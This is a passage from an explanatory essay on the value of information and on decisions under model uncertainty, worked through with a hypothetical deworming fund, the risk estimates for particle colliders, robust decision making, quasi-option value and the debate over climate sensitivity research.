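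Strong and colleagues acknowledge that defensible judgements about such errors are likely to be difficult. In the fund's case, they could be badly wrong. Suppose its analyst has only the proportional model, in which tablets yield 40 units, and adds a normally distributed error with mean zero and a standard deviation of 10. Tablets would then be worse than cash only if the error were below −30, and learning the error would be worth about 0.004 units. But the fund gives a probability of 0.7 to the threshold model, which corresponds to an error of −50. An analyst who had never thought of a threshold would be unlikely to choose a distribution that made an error of that size so probable.

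Johnson, Woodcock and colleagues (2019), in *A guide to Value of Information methods for prioritising research*, recommend using wide ranges where there are no data, so that a low value can confidently rule out more research. A high value from such ranges, like the one for fire in New South Wales, doesn't establish that more research is worthwhile. The advice also assumes that the model already includes every quantity that might matter. When there are a few well-described rival models, as in the worm case, averaging is the better method because it keeps the sharp difference between them. Error terms suit a model with many small simplifications and no developed alternative.

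### When the calculation may be flawed

The chance that a model is wrong matters most when its result is a very small probability. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, argue that such a figure is really the probability of the event if the argument behind it is sound. Let *X* be a catastrophe and *A* the claim that the argument is sound. Then

P(*X*) = P(*X* given *A*) × P(*A*) + P(*X* given not-*A*) × P(not-*A*)

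Suppose experts calculate that the probability of a catastrophe is one in a billion, and there is only a one in a thousand chance that their argument has a serious flaw. If it does, the probability of the catastrophe is one in a thousand. The second part of the formula then comes to one in a million, so the overall probability is about a thousand times what the experts calculated, and almost all of it comes from the possibility that their argument is flawed.

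A flaw rate of one in a thousand is not pessimistic. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers if all of them received as much scrutiny as those in the top journals, and many flawed papers are never retracted. Ord and colleagues distinguish flaws in the theory, in the model and in the calculation. Lord Kelvin's estimate that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old was wrong because of a flaw in the theory, since physicists of his day didn't know about radioactive heating. The 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test had a flaw in the model. Its designers understood the theory and expected a yield of 4 to 8 megatons, but their model left out a reaction that supplied most of the energy, and the yield was 15 megatons.

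Their main example is the fear that a particle collider might destroy the Earth. One analysis for a collider at Brookhaven in the United States put the risk from a hypothetical form of matter below two in a billion per year. The analysis had about 30 steps. If each step had a one in ten thousand chance of error, the chance of at least one error would be about 0.3%, more than a million times the calculated risk. The collider had run for five years before Tegmark and Bostrom noticed a gap in the safety argument. The argument relied partly on the Earth having survived natural collisions, but observers could only exist on a planet that had survived. Tegmark and Bostrom's corrected estimate was even lower, less than one in a trillion per year.

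*Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) applies the same reasoning to courts. It reports that physicist Michelangelo Mangano spoke of a probability below 10⁻⁴⁰ for a black-hole disaster at the Large Hadron Collider. A judge learns little from this figure, because the chance of a mistake in the argument behind it is far larger.

A flaw could also mean that the true risk is lower, but a probability of one in a billion can fall by at most one in a billion, while it could rise by far more. The adjustment is negligible for ordinary risks, where it might turn 10% into 10.001%. Ord and colleagues accept that their own argument could also be flawed. Even if there were a 90% chance that people should take the experts' figure at face value, the probability in the example would be about one in ten million, a hundred times the original figure.

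The weak point is the probability of catastrophe if the argument fails. Ord and colleagues admit that people have very little idea what this probability is for the collider, and their one in a thousand is only an illustration. At one in a million, the overall probability in the example would be two in a billion, and the correction would hardly matter. Finding a flaw in a proof of safety returns people to what they would have believed without the proof, rather than giving them evidence of danger. For most imagined disasters, they would already have thought the probability was small. Like the fund's missing model, a failed argument is a possibility with some probability and no agreed payoff.

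Testing such a risk directly is usually impractical, as it was for Weinberg's reactors, and the only direct test of a collider's safety is to switch it on. But checking the argument mainly takes a few experts' time. Others can repeat the calculation, look for a separate argument that doesn't share its assumptions, or form a team to try to show that the danger is real. They can also use the same method to predict smaller, more common accidents and compare the predictions with the record.

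Such a check can change a decision. Suppose that an experiment's benefits would justify at most 1,000 expected deaths, and that a catastrophe would kill 6.5 billion people. If the chance of catastrophe is one in a million, the expected death toll is about 6,500, so the experiment shouldn't go ahead. A review that would catch 90% of serious flaws will very likely find none. That result would lower the chance of a flaw to about one in ten thousand and the expected toll to about 660, so the experiment could go ahead. The review's expected value is therefore about the same as that of preventing 340 deaths, the difference between 1,000 and 660.

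A second review would add much less if the reviewers relied on the same theory and missed the same flaws. Giddings and Mangano's safety analysis of the Geneva collider is stronger in this respect. They argued that any black holes would evaporate, and that any that didn't would probably keep an electric charge that made them stop harmlessly in matter. They also argued that if both claims were wrong, black holes dangerous enough to consume the Earth quickly would have destroyed dense stars long ago.

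Checking the calculations would help the fund much less with its doubt about worms. Both models are simple and free of arithmetical errors, and only evidence about lightly infected children could show which one is right.

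## Acting well without the answer

The fund has to make its grant this year, long before any trial could show whether light infections do harm. The fourth premise of the argument for research is that no available policy makes that answer unnecessary, but four kinds of policy might. The fund could choose a robust option, which is acceptable under either model, or an adaptive policy, which changes with the evidence. It could also wait, avoiding anything it can't undo, or spread its money across several programmes so that no single mistake spoils the whole grant. All four have drawbacks, which the fund should compare with those of doing the research.

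### Two new options

Suppose the fund thinks of an option C, which is to test a few children in every village, give tablets in the villages with the most worms, and give cash in the rest. Its payoffs, invented like the earlier numbers, are 25 units under model 1 (proportional harm) and 8 under model 2 (a threshold).

Someone who knew which model was true would never choose C, because tablets for everyone yield 40 under model 1 and cash yields 10 under model 2. But C's expected payoff is 0.3 × 25 + 0.7 × 8 = 13.1, which makes it the best choice for a fund that doesn't know. With a complete answer the fund could still expect 19, so the value of perfect information falls from 9 to 5.9. The study with an accuracy of 0.8 loses a larger share of its value, falling from 4.4 to 1.3. A study now needs an accuracy above about 0.74 to be worth anything, up from about 0.61.

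C alone raises the fund's expected payoff by 3.1 units, and the study alone raises it by 4.4. Together they also raise it by 4.4, because the fund would choose tablets or cash rather than C once it had the study's result. If the fund could design C in a few months, it would get most of the benefit of a ten-year study without the wait.

Other new options make the answer more valuable. Suppose that instead of C the fund discovers option D, which is to pay the regional government to spend the budget of its small deworming programme on vaccination. This loses 30 units under model 1, because children miss a treatment that works, and gains 30 under model 2.

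| Options open to the fund | Best choice now | Expected payoff now | Expected payoff with a complete answer | Value of perfect information | Value of a study with accuracy 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cash, tablets | Cash | 10 | 19 | 9 | 4.4 |
| Cash, tablets, C | C | 13.1 | 19 | 5.9 | 1.3 |
| Cash, tablets, D | D | 12 | 33 | 21 | 11.2 |

D is also the best choice when the fund doesn't know which model is true, with an expected payoff of 12. But a fund that knew could now gain 40 under model 1 or 30 under model 2, so the value of perfect information rises to 21. A new option raises the value of an answer if it adds more to the fund's expected payoff with the answer than without it, and lowers that value if it adds less.

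### Searching for a robust option

The fund can look for options like C by comparing regret, which is the gap between an option's payoff in a particular future and the best payoff available in that future. With cash, tablets and C available, cash has a regret of 30 under model 1 and 0 under model 2, tablets have 0 and 20, and C has 15 and 2. The fund can calculate these regrets without estimating how likely each model is. If it does assign probabilities, the expected regret of its best option equals the value of perfect information. With probabilities of 0.3 for model 1 and 0.7 for model 2, the best option is C, and the value of perfect information is 0.3 × 15 + 0.7 × 2 = 5.9.

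Real decisions may involve dozens of unknowns. Lempert, Popper and Bankes (2003), in *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years*, describe a method for these called robust decision making, which they developed at RAND, an American research organisation. They designed it for cases where the people involved don't know, or can't agree on, the right model, the probabilities or how to value the outcomes. It works roughly as follows:

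1. List the available actions, the uncertainties nobody controls, the possible relationships between them, and the standards by which different people would judge the results.
2. Have a computer generate a large set of scenarios, from hundreds to millions, each combining one possible future with one strategy.
3. Calculate the regret of each strategy in each future, by each standard, and pick a candidate whose regret is nearly always small.
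4. Search for plausible futures in which the candidate does badly.
5. Redesign the strategy to cope with those futures, and search again.
6. When time or ideas run out, work out how likely the remaining bad futures would have to be for a different strategy to be the better bet.

Lempert, Popper and Bankes tried the method on sustainable development in the twenty-first century, using a modified version of the Wonderland simulation. They began with 16 fixed strategies for speeding up the fall in pollution per unit of economic output. Each raised the yearly rate of decline by 0, 1, 2 or 4 percentage points in the rich North and by one of the same amounts in the poor South. All 16 failed badly across a wide range of futures on at least one of four measures of human welfare. A slight speed-up did too little if the economy grew much faster than pollution per unit of output fell. A crash effort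 imposed unnecessary costs if pollution would have fallen enough without it.

They then tried strategies that set a pollution target for 2010 and adjusted policy each year to meet it. These did better, but a computer search for the worst case of one such strategy found a future in which cleaner growth in the South cost about ten times as much as in the past, and meeting the target there made its economy collapse. So they added a safety valve, which relaxed the target whenever the yearly cost exceeded 1% of a region's GDP. The new strategy did well in nearly all the futures, though a further search found some exceptions. *Shaping the Future* (Popper, Lempert and Bankes, 2005) suggests a safety valve of this kind for cuts in greenhouse gas emissions.

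Lempert and colleagues present the exercise as a demonstration, not as policy advice. Low regret also means only that no other strategy on the list would have done much better, so all of them may have low regret in a future where every strategy leads to disaster.

The set of futures matters as much as the list of strategies. The slight speed-up did well in three scenarios based on work by the Global Scenarios Group: a continuation of present trends, a social breakdown and a change in people's values. An analyst who tested it only against those three would have called it robust, but small changes to the assumptions behind the breakdown scenario made it fail.

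Lempert and colleagues would rather include a few implausible futures than leave out one that might matter. But they accept that a set containing every imaginable future would support no useful conclusion. Somebody has to decide which futures are plausible, and this judgement partly replaces the probabilities used in other methods. Some philosophers doubt that any option is robust once unforeseen effects are counted.

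### Changing course

The fund could also adopt a policy that changes with the evidence. Suppose it will make fifteen yearly grants, each for either cash or tablets. It could start with tablets, follow the treated children until their progress shows which model is right, and then continue with tablets or switch to cash.

Giving cash every year would yield 150 units, ignoring any discount for delay. If the answer shows up in the children's health after two grants, the adaptive policy yields 2 × 5 + 13 × 19 = 257. If it shows up only in their earnings, after ten grants, the policy yields 10 × 5 + 5 × 19 = 145, which is less than cash. When C is also available, the adaptive policy beats it only if the answer arrives within about six grants, because C would yield 196.5 without any learning.

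The fund has to pay for the early tablets in order to learn from them. It could spend less on them by putting a tenth of each grant into tablets and the rest into cash, if a tenth is enough to show an effect. That policy would in effect be a trial, and the fund should judge it as one.

An adaptive policy needs an early sign, a decision that somebody can still reverse when the sign appears, and a rule that people will follow. Lempert and colleagues warn that decision-makers sometimes pretend to be adaptive to put off a hard choice or leave it to someone else.

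### Adapting to an unpredictable climate

Dessai, Hulme and colleagues (2009) argued in *Do we need better predictions to adapt to a changing climate?* that societies can and must make good decisions about adaptation without accurate and precise predictions. Many scientists were then calling for a large new investment in climate modelling, and the paper disputed their frequent argument that societies would fail to adapt to climate change without better predictions.

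The blog post *Climate Models are the Answer* (Pielke, 2009) presents two views of how to plan for climate change. Gordon Brown, then the British prime minister, had proposed a $100 billion fund to help vulnerable countries adapt. Two British researchers wrote that highly accurate local predictions from climate models would be the best guide to spending it, and a summit of modellers had asked for a thousandfold increase in computing power. In reply, Pielke quotes a book chapter he wrote with Dessai, Hulme and Lempert. They pointed out that climate is usually only one factor in such decisions, and advised planners to test their plans against many plausible futures and choose one that works well enough across them.

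Suppose a town is replacing its storm drains. One model predicts that the heaviest downpours will become 10% heavier, and another predicts 40%. If most of the cost is in digging up the streets, the town can lay pipes big enough for the worse case at little extra cost, so it doesn't need to know which model is right. But a town deciding whether to move 500 houses away from a river has no similarly cheap way to prepare for the worse case, so it would pay a good deal for a forecast it could trust.

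The chapter concludes that society would benefit much more from understanding how vulnerable its decisions are to irreducible uncertainty than from more precise climate models. That is plausible for decisions like the one about drains, but less so for the one about houses. Studying the decisions first still makes sense, because it shows which of them a better forecast would change. But those decisions may be the hardest to help. *Climate prediction for adaptation* finds that the users who most want long-term predictions also need them to be the most accurate.

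### Waiting

Delaying an irreversible choice can have quasi-option value if more will be known later. The idea comes from two 1974 papers, one by Henry and the other Arrow and Fisher's *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*. Fisher (1997) restates their argument in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, using the example of a tract of land that its owner can either preserve or develop in each of two periods. Development is permanent, and the owner will know how much each use is worth by the start of the second period.

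In a version with invented numbers, developing the land now yields 4 units in the first period, while preserving it yields nothing. In the second period, developed land yields 20, and preserved land yields 30 or 0 with equal probability, for an average of 15.

An owner who develops now gets 4 + 20 = 24. An owner who waits will preserve the land if preservation turns out to be worth 30 and develop it otherwise, for an expected 0.5 × 30 + 0.5 × 20 = 25, so waiting is better. An analyst who replaced the uncertain benefit of preservation with its average would conclude that the owner should develop now, because they would expect an owner who waits to develop in the second period and get only 20. Fisher admits that generations of cost-benefit analysts, himself included, have made this substitution.

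The difference between 25 and 20 is the quasi-option value, which Fisher calls option value for short. With *B*ₚ for the second-period benefit of preserved land and *B*ₔ for that of developed land,

option value = E[max(*B*ₚ, *B*ₔ)] − max(E[*B*ₚ], E[*B*ₔ])

This has the same form as the value of perfect information, and the inequality behind Good's theorem shows that it can't be negative. Fisher stresses that postponing a decision has this value only if the owner will learn something in the meantime and still be free to choose.

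A positive option value doesn't always justify waiting. If developing the land now yielded 6 units in the first period instead of 4, the total would be 26, and the owner should develop it even though the option value would still be 5. Option value also wouldn't be a reason to wait if development were reversible, since the owner could develop now, collect the 4 units and reverse the development later.

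Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck worked out a similar idea for firms deciding when to invest, and Fisher argues that the two are formally equivalent. *On option values in environmental and resource economics* (Traeger 2014) distinguishes them more carefully. The environmental version measures what learning is worth if the owner preserves the land, which is 5 units in the example. Dixit and Pindyck's version measures the net value of preserving the land when the owner can expect to learn, which is 25 − 24 = 1. An analyst who counted all 5 units as the gain from waiting would overstate it. *Information and the concept of option value* (Hanemann 1989) adds that some of the conclusions change if the owner can develop part of the land.

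The fund won't learn anything about worms just by waiting. But suppose someone else is running a decisive ten-year trial, and the fund can hold its money and make a grant of the same size at the end. It would then expect 19 units, worth about 12.8 today at a 4% discount rate. That is better than giving cash now but slightly worse than C. If the trial's accuracy were only 0.8, waiting would be worth about 9.7, less than giving cash now.

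Waiting can also be irreversible. The OECD notes that a policy's benefits and costs may both be impossible to recover, and cites fishing fleets as an investment that owners can't readily convert to other uses. A fund that waits avoids spending money on useless tablets, but children who grow up in the meantime can't get the treatment later.

### Spreading the money

The fund might split its grant between cash and tablets. If each programme's payoff is proportional to the money spent on it, a split can't have a higher expected payoff than the better programme alone. An even split yields 25 under model 1 and nothing under model 2, so its expected payoff is 7.5, halfway between those of the two programmes.

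Splitting does limit regret. If the fund puts 60% into tablets and 40% into cash, its regret is 12 under either model, and no other split has a lower worst-case regret. The statistician L. J. Savage described a rule of choosing the option whose largest possible regret is smallest. A fund that followed it would choose this split, with an expected payoff of 7 instead of the 10 from cash. The rule also ignores probabilities. Even if the fund thought model 1 had only a 1% chance of being right, it would still put 60% into tablets under this rule, for an expected payoff of −1.7. Lempert and colleagues acknowledge that the rule can be too sensitive to unlikely disasters, which is partly why they look for small regret across many futures instead of applying it mechanically.

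Spreading money across programmes can raise the expected payoff when the first dollars spent on each do the most good, or when the programmes work better together. Langtry and Choudhary (2025) studied a case of the second kind in *The value of hedging against energy storage uncertainties when designing energy parks*. They modelled wind turbines, solar panels and storage supplying a hydrogen plant, based on a 250-megawatt plant proposed for the port of Rotterdam. The developer could store energy in lithium-ion, sodium-sulphur or vanadium flow batteries, or as compressed air. Nobody knows exactly how these technologies will perform at large scale, so they gave each one a range of possible costs, lifetimes and efficiencies.

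In the paper's model, the developer makes an initial design, builds a small demonstrator of the chosen technology, and then fixes the final amounts of wind, solar and storage. The demonstrator measures performance with some error. The paper simulates 250 possible sets of measurements and finds the cheapest design for each. The table gives the average yearly cost of the park in millions of euros.

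| | One storage technology installed | Two installed |
|---|---|---|
| Design fixed at the start | 124.1 | 114.0 |
| Sizes revised after measuring the chosen technology | 102.0 | 87.5 |
| All four measured, and both sizes and choice revised | 88.7 | 85.7 |

Sodium-sulphur looked best at the start. If the developer pursued only that technology, measuring it and then revising the sizes saved €22.1 million a year, or 18%. If the developer kept all four technologies open until the measurements were in, it switched to a different one in 53% of the simulations, nearly always lithium-ion. Keeping them open saved a further €13.3 million a year, or €266 million over twenty years, while developing the other three would cost an estimated €60 million.

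Installing two technologies made it much less important to keep the option of switching to others. Lithium-ion batteries, for example, can handle small, quick exchanges of energy while compressed air stores larger amounts for longer. That option was now worth only €1.8 million a year, or €36 million over twenty years, slightly less than its estimated cost of €40 million. But the value of measuring the chosen technologies and revising their sizes rose from €22.1 million to €26.5 million a year, because the developer had more to adjust.

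The verdict against keeping the other technologies open is close. Langtry and Choudhary assumed that developing each technology costs €20 million, which they considered conservative because British government grants for mid-scale demonstrators had been around €10 million. At €10 million each, the option to switch would cost €20 million and be worth having.

The value of measuring is also less stable than the table suggests. With one technology installed, it rose to €39.2 million a year when Langtry and Choudhary raised electricity prices by 10%, and to €32.1 million when they lowered prices by 10%. They caution that they studied a single illustrative park and that others may differ.

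### Decisions with no middle course

Some decisions have no robust option and leave no time to wait or adapt. A stroke can be caused by a blocked artery or by bleeding in the brain. A drug that dissolves clots can save a patient with a blockage but kill one with a bleed. Giving half a dose doesn't solve the problem, doctors can't take the drug back, and brain tissue may be dying while they wait. Like option D, the drug does a great deal of good or harm depending on a fact the decision-maker doesn't yet know, so that fact is well worth learning. Hospitals scan the patient's brain first, which takes minutes. If telling a blockage from a bleed took ten years, doctors would have to treat each patient on their best estimate of how likely each cause was.

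## A test case in climate science

Climate scientists have argued for decades over how much the planet will eventually warm if the carbon dioxide in the air doubles and stays doubled, a quantity they call equilibrium climate sensitivity. This question is as slow to answer as the fund's. In the late 1970s, a US National Academy of Sciences committee led by Jule Charney put the warming between 1.5 and 4.5°C. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, gave the same range in 2013.

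Nobody can measure climate sensitivity directly. Knutti and Hegerl (2008) explain in *The equilibrium sensitivity of the Earth's temperature to radiation changes* that the climate takes decades to centuries to settle after a change in carbon dioxide, and longer if the sensitivity is high. Scientists instead estimate the sensitivity from climate models, the warming of the past 150 years, the cooling that follows volcanic eruptions, and climates of the distant past.

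In October 2007 the journal *Science* published two papers that were pessimistic about this work. "Why Is Climate Sensitivity So Unpredictable?" argued that foreseeable research would narrow the range very little, and "Call Off the Quest" argued that governments could manage without a firm upper limit. If they were right, the second and fourth premises of the argument for research fail here.

### Feedbacks and the long tail

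Doubling the carbon dioxide would warm the planet by about 1.2°C if nothing else changed. But warmer air holds more water vapour, which is itself a greenhouse gas, and melting ice uncovers darker land and sea that absorb more sunlight. Suppose that each degree of warming causes a further *f* degrees through such feedbacks. Those *f* degrees then cause *f*² more, and so on. With *S*₀ for the warming without feedbacks, the total is

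*S* = *S*₀ × (1 + *f* + *f*² + …) = *S*₀ / (1 − *f*)

Roe and Baker (2007), in *Why Is Climate Sensitivity So Unpredictable?*, took *f* to be about 0.65, with a standard deviation of 0.13, which was typical of climate models at the time. An *f* of 0.65 gives a sensitivity of 3.4°C. Lowering *f* by one standard deviation, to 0.52, reduces the sensitivity by 0.9°C, to 2.5°C. Raising *f* by the same amount, to 0.78, increases the sensitivity by about 2°C, to 5.5°C. Symmetric uncertainty about the feedbacks therefore produces a skewed range of possible warming, with a long tail of high values. Roe and Baker fitted this formula to several published distributions that other scientists had reached by different methods, and most of them matched well.

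They concluded that foreseeable progress on the feedbacks would not narrow the range much, and predicted that the range in the next IPCC report would not be very different from the 2007 one. The following table tests the first claim by keeping the average *f* at 0.65 and changing only the standard deviation.

| Standard deviation of *f* | Sensitivity within one standard deviation | Chance of 4.5 to 8°C | Chance of more than 8°C |
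|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 2.2 to 8.0°C | 18% | 16% |
| 0.13 | 2.5 to 5.5°C | 20% | 6% |
| 0.10 | 2.7 to 4.8°C | 18% | 2% |
| 0.05 | 3.0 to 4.0°C | 5% | under 0.1% |

(The 16% includes 4% for an *f* of 1 or more, which would mean warming without limit and is physically impossible.)

Roe and Baker stressed that halving the uncertainty about *f* from 0.20 to 0.10 would not change the chance of a sensitivity between 4.5 and 8°C. But the same halving would remove most of the chance of more than 8°C, and a second halving would make a sensitivity above 4.5°C unlikely. The formula therefore doesn't imply that the question is unanswerable.

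Roe and Baker's figures also show that a large improvement could come from research on clouds. In one group of climate models, water vapour and related effects contributed 0.31 to *f* (standard deviation 0.04), ice and snow contributed 0.09 (standard deviation 0.02), and clouds contributed 0.22 (standard deviation 0.12). Clouds therefore accounted for nearly all the disagreement. If researchers learned the cloud feedback exactly and the other figures were right, the standard deviation of *f* would fall from 0.13 to about 0.045, and the range of sensitivities would shrink from 2.4–4.8°C to 2.8–3.6°C. In the other group of models, the standard deviation would fall only to about 0.085.

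Their pessimism therefore depended on a forecast that nobody would soon learn that much about clouds. The forecast was reasonable, since the uncertainty had narrowed little in thirty years, but the mathematics of feedback couldn't establish how research would go.

### The case for calling off the quest

Myles Allen and David Frame, both then at Oxford, published "Call Off the Quest", a commentary on Roe and Baker's paper. They objected to the search for an upper limit on climate sensitivity, though not to studying feedbacks, and their argument had three steps.

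They first claimed that present observations can't distinguish a sensitivity of 4°C from one above 6°C. The physics supports this claim for the recent record. The oceans delay warming by taking up heat. Knutti and Hegerl also point out that as sensitivity rises, warming in the first decades depends less and less on it. Pollution particles that reflect sunlight may also have offset part of the warming so far. A planet with a sensitivity of 6°C and a lot of reflective pollution could have warmed as much by 2007 as one with a sensitivity of 4°C and less pollution.

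But a post on RealClimate, a blog by climate scientists, replied that past climates could limit the tail. It cited Annan and Hargreaves, who had combined twentieth-century observations with evidence from the last ice age and found a high probability that the sensitivity was below 4.5°C. However, the post acknowledged that climate modellers struggled to explain the warmth of the Eocene, some 50 million years ago, and that small increases in the feedbacks could account for it.

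Allen and Frame's second claim was that any upper limit depends on statistical choices that no data can settle. Suppose an analyst considers sensitivities from 1.2 to 10°C. Starting with every sensitivity equally likely gives values above 6°C a 45% chance. Starting with every value of *f* from 0 to 0.88 equally likely covers the same sensitivities but gives values above 6°C only a 9% chance. If observations fit 4°C and 6°C about equally well, much of this gap will remain. According to Knutti and Hegerl, most studies started from equal probabilities for sensitivities, while Roe and Baker's formula corresponds to equal probabilities for feedbacks. The claim holds while the evidence is weak, but the starting point matters less as the evidence gets stronger.

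Finally, Allen and Frame argued that governments don't need to know the upper limit if they keep revising their targets. At the time, many people wanted to stabilize the concentration of carbon dioxide at 450 parts per million, compared with about 280 before industrialization. That concentration would eventually cause about 2.1°C of warming if the sensitivity is 3°C, and 4.1°C if it is 6°C. A government needs to know which sensitivity is right if it fixes the target permanently, but not if it will lower the target should the planet warm quickly. In *Exactly how sensitive is our climate?*, Oxford's announcement of the commentary, Frame said that our descendants could confirm a sensitivity as high as 5°C only by stubbornly holding concentrations constant for centuries, which they would have no reason to do.

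This argument for an adaptive policy depends on successors who will carry the policy out. Allen acknowledged this by making his conclusion conditional on our descendants having "the good sense to adapt their policies". RealClimate agreed that policies should adapt, but thought the commentary relied too much on being able to tighten them later. If governments react late to fast warming, they will probably overshoot any temperature target, and correcting the mistake will be very expensive. The post therefore recommended starting with a target well below 450. One reader pointed out that climate policies are generally easier to loosen than to tighten, because firms want predictable prices for long-term investments. Another noticed that Allen and Frame opposed an early target partly because politicians might be unable to lower it, yet trusted later politicians to adapt.

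Some invented numbers show how much depends on this trust. Suppose there is a 20% chance that the sensitivity is high. A strict target costs 4 units and prevents serious harm whatever the sensitivity. A loose target costs 1 unit, which is enough if the sensitivity is ordinary. If the sensitivity is high, people who see fast warming can tighten the target later for another 10 units. If they don't tighten it, the damage costs 40 units.

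If successors are certain to act, starting loose has an expected cost of 1 + 0.2 × 10 = 3, which is better than 4. If there is only an even chance that they will act, the expected cost is 6. Starting loose is better only if that chance is above 83%.

A government that learned the sensitivity today would choose the right target from the start, at an expected cost of 1.6 units. Knowing the sensitivity would be worth 2.4 units to a government that has no trust in its successors and so chooses the strict target, and 1.4 units to one that trusts them completely. Being able to revise the target later reduces the value of knowing the sensitivity now but doesn't eliminate it, because tightening the target late costs more than starting with a strict one.

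It also takes time to learn from the climate which policy is right. Mori and Shiogama (2018), in *The value of knowledge accumulation on climate sensitivity uncertainty*, estimated how quickly ordinary temperature records will reduce uncertainty about warming in the 2090s. They treated the output of 14 climate models as future observations and checked how well each decade of data predicted the end of the century. The records should remove more than 60% of the uncertainty by 2039 and about 80% by 2089. Before 2030 they are too short for the method to work reliably. So Allen and Frame were right that the necessary signal will arrive, but a government that started waiting for it in 2007 would wait about thirty years.

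### Ten trillion dollars

The transient climate response is the warming reached after atmospheric carbon dioxide has risen by 1% a year for 70 years, which is just long enough for it to double. In *The $10 trillion value of better information about the transient climate response* (2015), Chris Hope of Cambridge Judge Business School estimated that roughly halving the uncertainty in this quantity would be worth $10.3 trillion in 2005 dollars if governments could use the result to adjust emissions in 2020, and $9.7 trillion if they could do so by 2030.

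His model, PAGE09, links emissions to their economic consequences. *Mimi-PAGE, an open-source implementation of the PAGE09 integrated assessment model* describes how it works. The user supplies population, income and an emissions policy for eight world regions. The model calculates the resulting temperatures and sea levels up to the year 2200. From these it calculates four kinds of harm: losses to industries such as farming, losses without a market price such as deaths, coastal flooding, and a sudden large loss if the climate passes a tipping point. It adds the costs of cutting emissions and of adapting. Many inputs are probability distributions, which the model samples by Monte Carlo simulation. Hope used it to find the best path for emissions and to calculate how much better that path could be if governments knew more.

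The size of the result is less surprising given how much money carbon policies involve. Carbon Brief's *Reconciling the science, economics and policy of climate sensitivity* reports another calculation by Hope with the same model. If the transient response is 1.4°C instead of 1.8°C, a tonne of carbon dioxide does about $80 of damage instead of $100. Suppose every extra dollar on a worldwide carbon price cuts emissions by 100 million tonnes a year. Setting the price at $100 when $80 is right would then cut 2 billion tonnes too many each year. The loss would average $10 a tonne, or $20 billion a year, which adds up to a very large sum over many decades.

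But the example works only if governments set the price by this kind of calculation. If a government's carbon price is $5, it is far too low under either estimate, and learning which is right would not change what the government should do. Cambridge Judge Business School's *The value of climate change research* (2015) quotes Hope as acknowledging that the $10 trillion "will only be realised if appropriate action is taken". He added that better information might be valuable even if governments don't act optimally.

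Hope's estimate also doesn't directly contradict Allen and Frame, because the transient response is a different quantity from equilibrium sensitivity. PAGE09 calculates equilibrium sensitivity from the transient response and the planet's response time. With a transient response of 1.8°C, it gives an equilibrium sensitivity of about 3.2°C if the response time is 35 years, and 4.9°C if it is 70 years. Planets with these two response times would warm by the same amount over the 70 years used to define the transient response, and would differ mainly in how much they warmed afterwards.

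A government that revises its policy every decade depends much more on the transient response than on equilibrium climate sensitivity. The adaptive policy that Allen and Frame recommended is therefore a reason to study the transient response, but it weakens the case for finding the upper limit of equilibrium sensitivity. Hope's estimates for the two dates also suggest that research on the transient response is not very urgent, since a result that arrives ten years later loses only about 6% of its value.

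Research may be more valuable to governments that aim for a fixed temperature than to those that weigh costs against damage. Mori and Shiogama found that information becomes much more valuable as the target becomes stricter. *How do climate-related uncertainties influence 2 and 1.5 °C pathways?* estimates that the carbon price needed in 2100 to meet a 2°C target could be anywhere from about $180 to $730 a tonne because of uncertainty about the climate and the carbon cycle, but governments don't have to set that price today.

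### Better satellites

Governments might also pay to learn faster. CLARREO is a proposed set of satellites that would measure the Earth's radiation more accurately than existing ones, and so detect a trend in temperature sooner. Cooke, Golub and colleagues (2016), in *Using the social cost of carbon to value earth observing systems*, calculated what the head start would be worth:

1. Draw a value of climate sensitivity at random from Roe and Baker's distribution, and work out how fast the planet would warm if emissions continued unchecked.
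2. Find the year in which each set of satellites would be 95% confident that the planet is warming by more than 0.2°C a decade.
3. In that year, switch the world to one of three paths with lower emissions, choosing the path with the highest expected benefit after costs.
4. Compare the results with the new satellites and with the existing ones, and average over 924 draws.

Doubling the length of the record divides the error in a measured trend by about 2.8. If climate sensitivity is between 3.4 and 4.7°C, the new satellites would trigger the alarm in 2040. The existing ones would do so by then only if the sensitivity were above about 8.5°C.

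Cooke and colleagues valued the earlier warning at $16.7 trillion if people discount future benefits at 2.5% a year, $9 trillion at 3%, and $1.07 trillion at 5%. Bruce Wielicki of NASA, one of Cooke's co-authors, later suggested that a complete climate observing system might cost an extra $8 billion a year for at least thirty years. Over thirty years, that comes to $240 billion before discounting, well below the lowest estimate.

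The comparison is favourable partly because the calculation assumes that the world does nothing special about emissions until the alarm goes off, and then switches to a better path at once. An alarm would change less if governments had already started to cut emissions, and nothing if they ignored it. Cooke and colleagues also assumed that by 2020 someone would have found a way to greatly reduce the uncertainty about reflective pollution. Without that, scientists can learn much less about sensitivity from the temperature record.

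In one of Cooke and colleagues' results, earlier information does harm. They first assumed that the world always switches to the same emissions path after the alarm. The strictest path, based on the Stern Review of the economics of climate change, cuts emissions very sharply. At a discount rate of 5%, it costs more than the damage it prevents, so a world committed to it would lose $1.2 trillion by getting the alarm earlier. They remark that it is better to make a bad decision later than earlier. Good's theorem doesn't rule out such a loss, because a world that follows a fixed rule isn't choosing its best option. When Cooke and colleagues let the world choose its path after the alarm, the new satellites had a positive value at every discount rate.

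### When research widens the range

Uncertainty can grow during research, although we have so far assumed that research reduces it. In 2007 the IPCC raised the bottom of its likely range for climate sensitivity from 1.5 to 2°C and named about 3°C as the most likely value. In 2013 it moved the bottom back to 1.5°C and gave no best estimate.

Freeman, Wagner and Zeckhauser argue in *Climate Sensitivity Uncertainty* that lowering the bottom of the range of possible warming may be bad news, even though it makes mild warming more plausible. Damage usually grows faster than temperature, so the expected damage across a range of possible temperatures is greater than the damage at their average. A wider range can therefore make people willing to pay more to prevent climate change.

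They illustrate this with two sets of probabilities, one for each IPCC report.

| | Possible sensitivities (probability) | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Based on the 2007 report | 1.4°C (7%), 1.75°C (10%), 3°C (66%), 4.75°C (13%), 6.25°C (4%) | 3.12°C |
| Based on the 2013 report | 0.9°C (4%), 1.4°C (13%), 1.75°C (10%), 3.32°C (56%), 4.75°C (13%), 6.25°C (4%) | 3.12°C |

The second set has more probability at low values and no added probability at the highest values, but its expected damage is 3.6% higher if damage is proportional to the square of the warming.

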